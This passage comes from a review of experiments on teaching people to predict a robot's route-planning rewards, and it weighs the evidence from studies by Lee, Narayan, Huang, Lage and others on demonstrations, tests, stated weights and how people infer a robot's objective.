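3. After a wrong prediction, the learner immediately sees how it differs from the correct route.
4. The robot gives a remedial demonstration of the missed constraint on an uncluttered map, followed by a new test on a cluttered one.
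5. If the learner fails that test too, only tests and corrections follow until the learner gets one right. Then the next lesson begins.

A learner who passes every diagnostic test goes straight to the next lesson.

The teacher identifies the constraint the learner missed by subtracting the feature counts of the learner's route from those of the correct route. A learner who predicts that the robot will cross mud when it would take a two-step detour has missed the lower limit on the penalty for mud. A learner who predicts a four-step detour when the robot would cross the mud has missed the upper limit. A mistake can also reveal a gap unrelated to the current lesson, such as a wrong idea about recharging, and the remedial demonstration then addresses that gap.

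Lee and colleagues took two ideas from education research. One is the "zone of proximal development", the range of material that is neither too easy nor too hard for a learner at a given moment. The other is the testing effect, the finding that people learn more when they spend part of their study time answering questions.

The loop adapts to individual learners mainly after they make a mistake. Everyone gets the same lessons in the same order, with the same particle filter settings. Lee describes the approach as still largely one-size-fits-all.

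### Where the 43% comes from

The team recruited 206 people through Prolific and analyzed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three conditions:

- The open loop consisted of demonstrations only, which the 2022 method had selected in advance.
- The partial loop added a diagnostic test after each lesson and showed the correct route after a wrong answer.
- The full loop also included the remedial demonstrations and tests.

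Each participant learned the delivery and skateboard domains, again with abstract shapes for the objects. The team had changed the skateboard robot's reward since 2022. Every action now had a reward of −1, plus 0.825 for a move while riding the skateboard or 0.4875 for a move on the special path. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three conditions, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard, so tests replaced some demonstrations in the partial and full loops.

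Participants then predicted the robot's route on six new maps per domain. The main measure was the regret of their predictions.

| Condition | Delivery | Skateboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.210 | 0.624 | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | 0.162 | 0.412 | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.160 | 0.328 | 0.24 |

The reported 43% is the fall from 0.42 with the open loop to 0.24 with the full loop (p = 0.027). The open-loop baseline was a set of carefully chosen demonstrations, and the study had no group that saw random demonstrations or none. Lee (2024), in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, gave the figure as 41% while the paper was still under review.

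Most of the reduction came from the skateboard domain, where the difference between the full and open loops was significant on its own (p = 0.014). The skateboard domain's share was larger partly because of how the rewards were scaled. Lee and colleagues scaled each domain's weights to length 1, so one wasted step lowers the reward by 0.21 in the delivery domain but by 0.72 for a robot on foot in the skateboard domain. The open-loop group's regret was equivalent to about 1.0 wasted steps per map in the delivery domain and 0.9 in the skateboard domain. The full loop reduced these losses by about 0.2 and 0.4 steps, so it still helped more in the skateboard domain, but the gap between the domains was smaller. The same differences were significant when Lee divided each regret by the reward of the best route.

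Lee's thesis adds that the team found no significant differences when they scored predictions only as right or wrong, as in the earlier experiments. The paper omits this result. People taught with the full loop made mistakes that lost less reward on average, but the study doesn't show that they predicted more routes exactly.

The study's procedure also makes the comparison less reliable. The team ran the full loop first because they needed to know how many demonstrations and tests it would use before setting up the other conditions, so they could not have randomly assigned people to all three conditions at once. They also excluded two people, both from the full loop. One had passed every diagnostic test, and the other had failed similar remedial tests so often that the team suspected inattention. These exclusions probably shift the average in opposite directions.

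Participants did not report learning more with the full loop. The type of loop had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood the robot (p = 0.41) or on how much they felt each demonstration or test had helped (p = 0.22). Usability ratings differed significantly only in the skateboard domain, where participants rated the partial loop lower than the open loop (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), although Lee later wrote that closed-loop teaching raised usability ratings in one domain. Several people in the partial loop asked for more demonstrations. Lee suspects that people find it frustrating to learn that an answer is wrong without further instruction.

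At the end of each domain, participants also guessed the weights, and Lee checked whether they had the signs right. In the delivery domain, 40 of 68 people got them right after the full loop, compared with 34 of 66 after the open loop. In the skateboard domain the numbers were 37 of 68 and 36 of 66, although regret had fallen by almost half. Many people evidently learned to predict better routes but could not say which features the robot sought and which it avoided.

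### Feedback or adaptation?

The partial loop adds tests and corrections to the planned lessons, and the full loop also adapts the teaching to each learner's mistakes. Average regret fell by 0.13 from the open to the partial loop and by another 0.05 from the partial to the full loop, so about 70% of the average improvement came with the tests and corrections. But neither step was statistically significant, so the study supports the full loop as a whole without showing how much each part contributed.

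Even a significant gap between the partial and full loops would not have settled whether adaptation helps. The median number of tests was the same in both conditions, but a person who struggled in the full loop could receive many more. That extra practice might lower regret even if the additional maps were unrelated to the person's mistakes. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra practice, researchers could give each person in a comparison group the sequence that the loop had generated for someone else. Both groups would then get the same amount of instruction, but only the full-loop group's instruction would be matched to its mistakes.

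The partial loop does not isolate feedback either, because it adds both the effort of making a prediction and the correction that follows. The testing effect suggests that the effort alone may help. A group that took the diagnostic tests without seeing the correct routes would have shown how much the corrections added.

Learners can also help choose the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Qian and Unhelkar in which people could request particular demonstrations from an agent. A mixture of requested demonstrations and ones chosen by the agent gave the best results, and people preferred it.

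### Correcting a robot's wrong route

Showing a wrong route can be useful in teaching because it gives the learner an explicit counterfactual, which the teacher would otherwise have to guess. If a lesson shows the robot crossing mud and then taking the better detour, the learner sees both routes and only has to work out why the detour is better.

School pupils who explain and correct wrong answers in mathematics often do better on later tests, even if they show no immediate benefit. Rithika Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (dated May 2025, appeared online in August 2026), tested whether the same is true of people learning about a robot.

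She used the partial loop with the delivery and skateboard domains and varied only the tests within the lesson between groups. The control group predicted the robot's route, as before. The self-explanation group also wrote down their reasoning. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained the error, and entered and explained the right route. All three groups saw the same demonstrations and test maps, and anyone who answered wrongly saw the correct route.

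The wrong routes came from mistakes people made in the team's earlier study. If most of the wrong answers on a map followed the same route, Narayan used that route. Otherwise she looked for different routes that implied the same misconception. On one map, for example, two common answers crossed the mud at different points but had the same length and total reward. Both implied that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps.

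Thirty-nine people took part: 14 in the control group, 13 in the self-explanation group and 12 in the erroneous-example group. They took one test right after the lesson, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for another. Narayan had expected the erroneous-example group to do best and the control group worst. The results supported none of her six hypotheses.

| Outcome | p-value for differences between groups |
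|---|---|
| Correct routes, immediate test | 0.53 |
| Regret, immediate test | 0.70 |
| Correct routes, delayed test | 0.87 |
| Regret, delayed test | 0.93 |
| Change in correct routes between tests | 0.59 |
| Change in regret between tests | 0.23 |

Ratings of how much each test had helped and how taxing the lesson was did not differ significantly either.

On average, the control group predicted slightly fewer routes correctly on the delayed test than on the immediate one, while the other two groups predicted slightly more. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group. The thesis's abstract presents these trends as evidence that the exercises improve retention, but with p-values of 0.59 and 0.23, chance could easily have produced them. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return, compared with two from each of the other groups.

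The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a similar experiment would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The lower figure looks optimistic, because Lee and colleagues had 68 per group and still could not distinguish the partial loop from either of the other two conditions. Some participants also wrote very brief or nonsensical explanations, so they may have done little of the thinking the exercise was meant to encourage.

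### Telling people the weights

Someone who is told the exact weights, and who knows the map and the possible moves, has all the information needed to predict the robot's route. They still have to plan the route from that information, and people may not do that well.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compares a broad range of ways to explain a reward, using a waypoint task and a grid world. Sanneman and Shah had proposed such an experiment in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). According to Lee, people did best when they received the feature weights directly, and they preferred this to the alternatives.

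The demonstrations in that comparison came from a method called Highlights, which picks states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. Such states show what the robot most needs to avoid but may reveal little about close trade-offs. For example, a person who sees a robot refuse to cross ten patches of mud to save one step learns almost nothing about whether it would cross one patch to save three. The result therefore does not show that stating the weights works better than demonstrations chosen to reveal the limits of a trade-off.

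Lee ran that comparison in his thesis, using the delivery and skateboard domains and three groups of 68 people. One group saw the weights as numbers and a bar graph and went straight to the final tests, with the numbers still on the screen. Another went through the full teaching loop without the numbers. The third got both the numbers and the teaching loop. The table gives each group's regret, with the equivalent number of wasted steps on foot in parentheses.

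| What people received | Delivery | Skateboard | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.254 (1.2 steps) | 1.070 (1.5 steps) | 0.66 |
| Full loop | 0.160 (0.8 steps) | 0.328 (0.5 steps) | 0.24 |
| Full loop and weights | 0.118 (0.6 steps) | 0.320 (0.4 steps) | 0.22 |

People who had only the weights predicted worst. In the skateboard domain, people who had the full loop did significantly better, with or without the weights. In the delivery domain, only those who had both the full loop and the weights did significantly better, although the result for the full loop alone was close to significant (p = 0.08). Adding the weights to the full loop made no significant difference to regret.

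Lee describes the assignment to groups as random, but the full-loop results match those of the 2024 study exactly. He seems to have reused the earlier group, in which case the comparison between demonstrations and weights is between people recruited at different times. The comparison between the weights alone and the weights with teaching does not have this problem. It also shows the larger difference, with teaching reducing average regret by two thirds.

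Practice may explain as much of that reduction as the demonstrations do. The full loop gave people many chances to plan routes and see corrections, while the weights-only group had no practice. A fourth group with the weights, practice maps and corrections, but no demonstrations, would have shown what the demonstrations added. Demonstrations may also help without practice, because the open-loop group from the 2024 study, which had demonstrations but no practice, had a regret of 0.42, compared with 0.66 for people who had only the weights. Lee does not report a statistical test of this difference, and the two groups again came from separate rounds of recruitment.

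### When numbers are enough

The skateboard domain shows why the weights alone may not be enough. Suppose the robot can walk to its goal in six steps, for a total penalty of 6. A skateboard lies three steps from the robot and seven from the goal. Fetching it takes three steps and a pickup, for a penalty of 4, and riding it seven steps adds 7 × (1 − 0.825) = 1.225. The total is 5.225, so the robot should fetch the skateboard, even though it then takes 11 actions to arrive. If the skateboard were one square over, four steps from the robot and six from the goal, the penalty would be 5 for fetching it and 1.05 for riding it. The total would be 6.05, so walking would be better.

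A person with the weights could do this arithmetic, but would have to think of both routes and add up each one to the end. A demonstration shows the result of the planning and draws attention to a route that the person might not have considered. The weights are easier to use when there is only one patch of mud. If the mud penalty is 3 and the action penalty is 1, a viewer can see almost at once that a two-step detour is worthwhile.

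Lee concludes that stating the weights becomes less sufficient as a domain becomes more complex. He lists the size of the map, the number of features and the way they interact among the likely causes. The results fit this conclusion. Adding the teaching loop to the weights had a benefit of about 0.6 steps per map in the delivery domain and 1.0 in the skateboard domain. But the domains differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference matters. Both also have only three features, and people may find a longer list of weights hard to take in. Lee cites an experiment in which people who saw every detail of a model that predicted apartment prices from eight features were worse at predicting its output than people who saw a version with two features, possibly because they had too much information.

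Stated weights can also make people overconfident. Before the final tests, the weights-only group rated its understanding at 4.21 out of 5, against 3.65 for the group that went through the full loop without the weights. The weights-only group also found its lesson easier to use. An engineer this confident might stop studying too soon, and a few test predictions would be a better guide to readiness. The group that got both the full loop and the weights rated its understanding at 4.19 and predicted well, so the weights may be worth including even though they did not lower regret. People in that group also reported paying more attention and said each demonstration or test helped them more.

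Several participants asked for something their condition did not include. One in the weights-only group suggested "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated", and one in the full-loop group wanted to know what moving onto the colored squares did.

A robot can also show its route and give the reason for choosing it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd et al., 2020) explains a plan by comparing its totals on each objective with those of Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning plans that no other plan can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. The delivery robot, for example, might explain that the straight route would save two steps but cross mud, and that it gives priority to avoiding the mud. This puts into words the inequality that a viewer would otherwise have to infer from the detour. In a user study, the explanations significantly improved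 people's understanding of the planner's trade-offs and their ability to judge whether its decisions were appropriate. Both outcomes concern decisions the planner had already made. Lee suggests adding such explanations to demonstrations but did not test the combination.

### Naming the feature a robot has misunderstood

Robots that are learning from people can also either show or tell. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The robot could show its mistake by carrying out the movement it rated best, or it could name the feature it was unsure about. The study measured the quality of the reward that the robot learned from people's corrections, but did not test whether people could predict the robot's behavior.

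The difficulty for the robot is that people do not attend equally to everything when they demonstrate a task. Someone who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or simply wasn't thinking about it. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own level of attention, β:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ)),

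where φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i along the route ξ. If βᵢ is zero, the weight wᵢ drops out, and the demonstrations carry no information about it.

The method looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, because people usually keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes high attention to the named feature and low attention to the others. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

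In the experiment, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand in three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first performed the movement it rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. Participants knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the experiment did not test its ability to find its own mistakes.

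When the robot named the feature, the reward it learned improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot move. Both differences from the naming condition were significant (p < 0.001), but the robot had used its assumptions about attention only in that condition. Without those assumptions, the reward learned in the naming condition also got worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumptions in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Most of the measured advantage therefore came from how the robot interpreted the corrections. Naming the feature justified that interpretation because people could then be expected to attend to that feature.

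People's demonstrations did change, however. They varied more on the features the robot had not named, as one would expect if people were concentrating on the named feature. After watching the robot move, people often misidentified the feature that needed correcting. A single movement can result from many different mistakes in the reward, and this ambiguity also affects someone learning a robot's weights.

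Even so, only five participants liked the explanation best. Five others preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred watching said it gave them a specific movement to fix. The conditions did not differ significantly in mental workload.

Showing people an example may work better when the robot chooses it to correct a particular false belief. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, tested this with 101 people who taught a simulated robot to set a table. Participants took turns with a simulated second teacher, whose lessons they could not see, so their idea of what the robot knew soon became outdated. In some conditions, the robot began each of the participant's rounds by showing two arrangements and marking the one it thought was better. It chose the pair either to summarize its beliefs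 or to correct as much as possible of the participant's estimated misunderstanding of those beliefs.

By the end, the robot's beliefs were closer to the true reward with corrective pairs than with summaries (p = 0.018) or with no message (p = 0.006), though the effects were small. This result includes what the robot learned from the simulated teacher. In the participants' own rounds, corrective pairs reduced the robot's regret more than no message did (p = 0.038), but not significantly more than summaries (p = 0.48). This experiment, too, measured what the robot learned and did not ask people to predict its behavior.

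## Evidence on how people infer a robot's objective

The methods for choosing demonstrations assume that a person learns in two steps. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the person first infers the reward weights from what the robot does, then plans with those weights to predict its route on a new map. But a person could instead predict the route by copying what the robot did on a similar map, and may then need different demonstrations.

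At least one participant in the team's 2021 experiments reasoned much as the methods assume. In a comment that Lee reprints, this person wrote five inequalities comparing the robot's choices in the delivery domain with giving up on the task. With the action weight set at −1, the inequalities put the mud weight below −3 and the reward for delivery above 20. The participant then settled on exactly −3 and 20. These values lie at a corner of the region defined by the inequalities, where delivering and giving up tie in two of the comparisons. Few people reason this explicitly, so researchers have to infer how people reason from their predictions and their comments on those predictions.

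### Rough inference about a self-driving car

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues asked whether a robot teaches better when it expects people to infer its weights imprecisely. They assumed, both there and in the 2019 journal version, which has the same title, that people need an accurate mental model of a robot's objective to anticipate what it will do. The robot was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Its reward had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from its goal.

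The exact learner in their study discards every weight vector under which another trajectory would have been better, as SCOT's learner does. The approximate learners instead measure how far the observed trajectory is from the one that would be best under the candidate weights. Huang and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

- Reward distance is how much less the observed trajectory is worth than the best one, by the candidate weights.
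- Physical distance is the average gap between the two trajectories at each moment.
- Strategy distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same broad plan, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinite if they don't.

For each measure d, the learner either keeps every set of weights for which d is at most a tolerance τ, or multiplies the probability of each set by e^(−λd), where λ sets how quickly belief falls with distance. The two rules are the same for strategy distance, so there are five approximate learners.

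The delivery robot's two-step detour shows how the exact rule differs from the two rules based on reward distance. The table uses τ = 0.5 and λ = 1, chosen here for illustration.

| Belief about the cost of mud | Reward distance | Exact | With tolerance | With falling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | discard | discard | × 0.14 |
| 1 step | 1 | discard | discard | × 0.37 |
| 1.9 steps | 0.1 | discard | keep | × 0.90 |
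| 3 steps | 0 | keep | keep | × 1 |

A learner that uses physical distance treats the first three beliefs alike, because all of them predict the same straight route through the mud.

For each learner, the robot chose from 21,216 traffic situations, repeatedly adding the one that most raised the learner's probability for the true weights. The exact learner needed only one example, because in that situation every candidate weight vector led to a slightly different trajectory. The robot gave the approximate learners more examples. Huang and colleagues picked values of τ and λ that led the robot to show the largest number of different examples, rather than fitting them to human data.

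They then showed the examples to 191 people, of whom 161 passed an attention check. In each of six new situations, participants picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was this rating, made negative if the choice was wrong.

People scored highest after seeing the examples chosen for a learner that uses physical distance and a fixed tolerance. They did significantly better than people who saw the exact learner's single example (p = 0.025), but examples chosen for most of the other approximate models helped little more than the exact learner's. Huang and colleagues singled out the best model after seeing the scores, and correcting for the choice among five models could raise the p-value to about 0.125. Each group also saw one fixed sequence of examples, so an unusually helpful sequence could explain part of the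 difference.

Physical distance gave the highest scores and reward distance the lowest, although the differences between the measures were not quite significant (p = 0.07). If these differences are real, people may be more likely to confuse trajectories that look alike than trajectories with similar rewards. Whether the model discarded weights or only lowered their probability made no significant difference.

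A follow-up study compared these lessons with eight situations drawn at random. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact learner's example seemed to do worse than the random ones.

The researchers noticed that people did well when they had seen the car use the strategy a test called for. People who had seen only the opposite strategy, such as merging ahead when the car should merge behind, did worse than people who had seen neither. A count of helpful examples, with examples of only the opposite strategy counted as negative, correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83), though Huang and colleagues devised the count after seeing the pattern. When they added examples to the best model's lesson so that it covered every strategy, people scored higher than with the random examples (p = 0.049, before any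 correction for multiple tests), but random examples that covered every strategy did not produce a significant improvement (p = 0.159).

Huang and colleagues conclude that IRL alone does not capture how people generalize. They suggest that people may copy behavior directly, use other features, or first guess the car's strategy and then the details. The pattern is evidence against the exact learner, who would have needed only one example, but someone who infers weights from incomplete evidence would make the same mistake. After the delivery robot's two-step detour, for example, a smaller share of the remaining beliefs correctly implies that it will cross mud to save four steps. Seeing one side of a trade-off can make even a perfectly logical learner worse at predicting the other side.

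### Learners who copy similar cases

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested copying directly. They built one algorithm that infers a reward and another that imitates without using a reward. The imitating learner links situations by similarity and spreads the demonstrated actions along the links, so a new situation gets the action shown in the situations most like it. SCOT chose the examples for the reward-inferring learner, with random ones added if it finished early. For the imitating learner, a greedy method added the example that most reduced the number of wrong predictions in other situations.

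One domain was a nine-by-nine grid of colored tiles, each color with its own reward. Another was an HIV treatment simulator, in which the agent reads six blood measurements and decides whether to give each of two drugs. The table shows how often each learner correctly predicted the agent's action from the examples that Lage and colleagues later used with people. The first number is for the nine questions they asked people, and the number in parentheses is for all situations not among the examples.

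| Domain | Examples chosen for | Imitating learner | Reward-inferring learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | imitation | 78% (63%) | 22% (20%) |
| Grid | reward inference | 11% (24%) | 100% (91%) |
| HIV treatment | imitation | 67% (89%) | 33% (44%) |
| HIV treatment | reward inference | 33% (76%) | 78% (91%) |

On the grid, each learner did about as badly as guessing when it received the other's examples. But in a third domain, based on Pac-Man, the reward-inferring learner did about equally well with either set of examples.

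Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people and showed each of them one set of examples from one domain. Participants predicted the agent's action in the nine new situations and described how they had decided. One researcher labeled the descriptions and another checked the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than having both label them independently.

In the HIV domain, 78% of participants described copying similar cases, and only one described anything like reward inference. Participants also answered more questions correctly after seeing examples chosen for imitation (45%) than after seeing examples chosen for reward inference (33%, p < 0.001), where guessing would give 25%. The nine questions probably exaggerate this benefit, because the researchers selected questions that the algorithms got wrong when given examples chosen for the other kind of learner. Across all the HIV situations,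 the imitating learner got 76% right even with examples chosen for reward inference, compared with 33% on the nine questions.

On the grid, 27% of people described reward inference and 15% described copying, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. People got 38% right with examples for imitation and 37% with examples for reward inference, which is not a significant difference. Those who described reward inference got 66% right, and those who described copying got 27%. The 20 people who described reward inference did no better with SCOT's examples than with the others, although SCOT's examples should have helped them most. That group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

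How people approached the task therefore depended on the domain. To infer a reward, people need to know what each action leads to, which is obvious on a grid but hard to work out for drugs and blood measurements. Lage and colleagues included the HIV domain partly for this reason. Their display also made it easy to copy the examples, because they stayed on the screen beside the questions. The delivery robot's task is more like the grid than the HIV domain.

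Some participants inferred a goal from the wrong features. On the grid, they thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it considered only tile color. These participants were reasoning about an objective, but it was not in the set of weight vectors the teacher expects them to choose from.

### What people write about their reasoning

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* has fuller accounts, because 25 of its participants had to explain their answers during the lesson. Two coders sorted 363 explanations into five categories:

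- Reward inference covers remarks about features, their costs and trade-offs, such as "testing my theory of green's value."
- Imitation covers references to earlier examples, such as "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."
- Procedural explanations restate the task, for instance that the robot has to reach its destination.
- Understanding covers statements of confusion or confidence.
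- Other covers the rest.

The two coders agreed on 78% of the sample they both labeled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement, so these figures imply about 41% agreement by chance. The categories are reasonably clear, but a fair number of explanations could belong to more than one.

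Narayan then classified each person by their most common type of explanation. Fifteen of the 25 mainly wrote about rewards, four restated the task, three commented on their understanding, two imitated and one fell under "other." The 15 who wrote about rewards predicted more routes correctly and had less regret than the other groups on both the immediate and the delayed test, though the one person under "other" sometimes did better. Narayan reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

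The scores do not show that reasoning about rewards causes better predictions. The comparison with imitation is based on two people. The "understanding" category includes statements of confusion, and a confused person is likely to score badly however they reason. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who has worked out that avoiding mud is worth a short detour can describe the trade-off, while someone who hasn't may only be able to restate the task. Narayan suggests that people who naturally reason about rewards may be better at this kind of prediction anyway. The higher scores of people who described reward inference in the study by Lage and colleagues are open to the same objections.

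The task may also partly explain why a large share of the explanations were about rewards. Some participants had to explain why a route was wrong, which encourages an answer about costs. Participants also knew in advance which features mattered, so they had the vocabulary for such an answer. A written reason may not describe how the person reached the prediction. The coders of the 2021 comments also agreed that four people seemed to switch between reward inference, copying and unclear reasoning during the study.

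Researchers could test for a causal effect by telling randomly chosen participants to estimate what each feature is worth and the rest to look for the most similar example. Both groups would then see the same demonstrations and take the same tests.

### Which departures would change the demonstrations

People plausibly infer weights in small grids where they know the features and can see where each move leads. The evidence for this is mostly what people say, and the HIV results show that the assumption can fail almost completely in another domain. There is less support for the assumption that people can then plan with the weights, because people who were told the delivery and skateboard robots' exact weights still predicted many routes badly.

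Copying would change the choice of demonstrations most. Suppose the delivery robot has shown that, for it, crossing one patch of mud is as bad as taking between two and four extra steps. On a new map, the direct route crosses three patches and the way around takes four extra steps. Someone who has inferred this range knows that crossing three patches is at least as bad as taking six extra steps, so the robot must go around, and demonstrating this map would add nothing. Someone who copies may remember that the robot walked through mud when the way around took four extra steps and predict that it will do so again, so that person needs to see the new map demonstrated. In general, a teacher of people who copy should choose demonstrations that resemble the maps those people will see, even when the demonstrations add no new constraint.

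When people rely on the wrong features, they need demonstrations that separate the real feature from the imagined one. If a viewer thinks the agent is heading for the center of the screen, the teacher can put the rewarding tile in a corner. This demonstration would be redundant under SCOT if the constraints on the tile colors were already known.

Imprecise inference might matter less for the delivery robot than for the car. On a grid, the routes through and around the mud are easy to tell apart, even when their values are close. A car's trajectory can shift by only a few centimeters as its weights change, so a teacher should avoid examples that only help someone who notices such shifts. Because people tend to generalize from one side of a trade-off, the teacher also needs to demonstrate the other side, which the counterfactual method already does.

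If people infer the weights correctly but plan badly, demonstrations that narrow the weights further will not help. These people need to see complete routes, or practice planning them, on maps where the best route is hard to find, for example because it includes a long detour to fetch a skateboard.

A teacher could also use the map with three patches of mud as a test before choosing the next demonstration. If the person predicts that the robot will go straight through, and their earlier answers showed that they knew the lower limit on the penalty for mud, this would suggest that they were copying. The three studies relied on overall scores or people's own descriptions, and none sorted individuals by their answers to questions like this.
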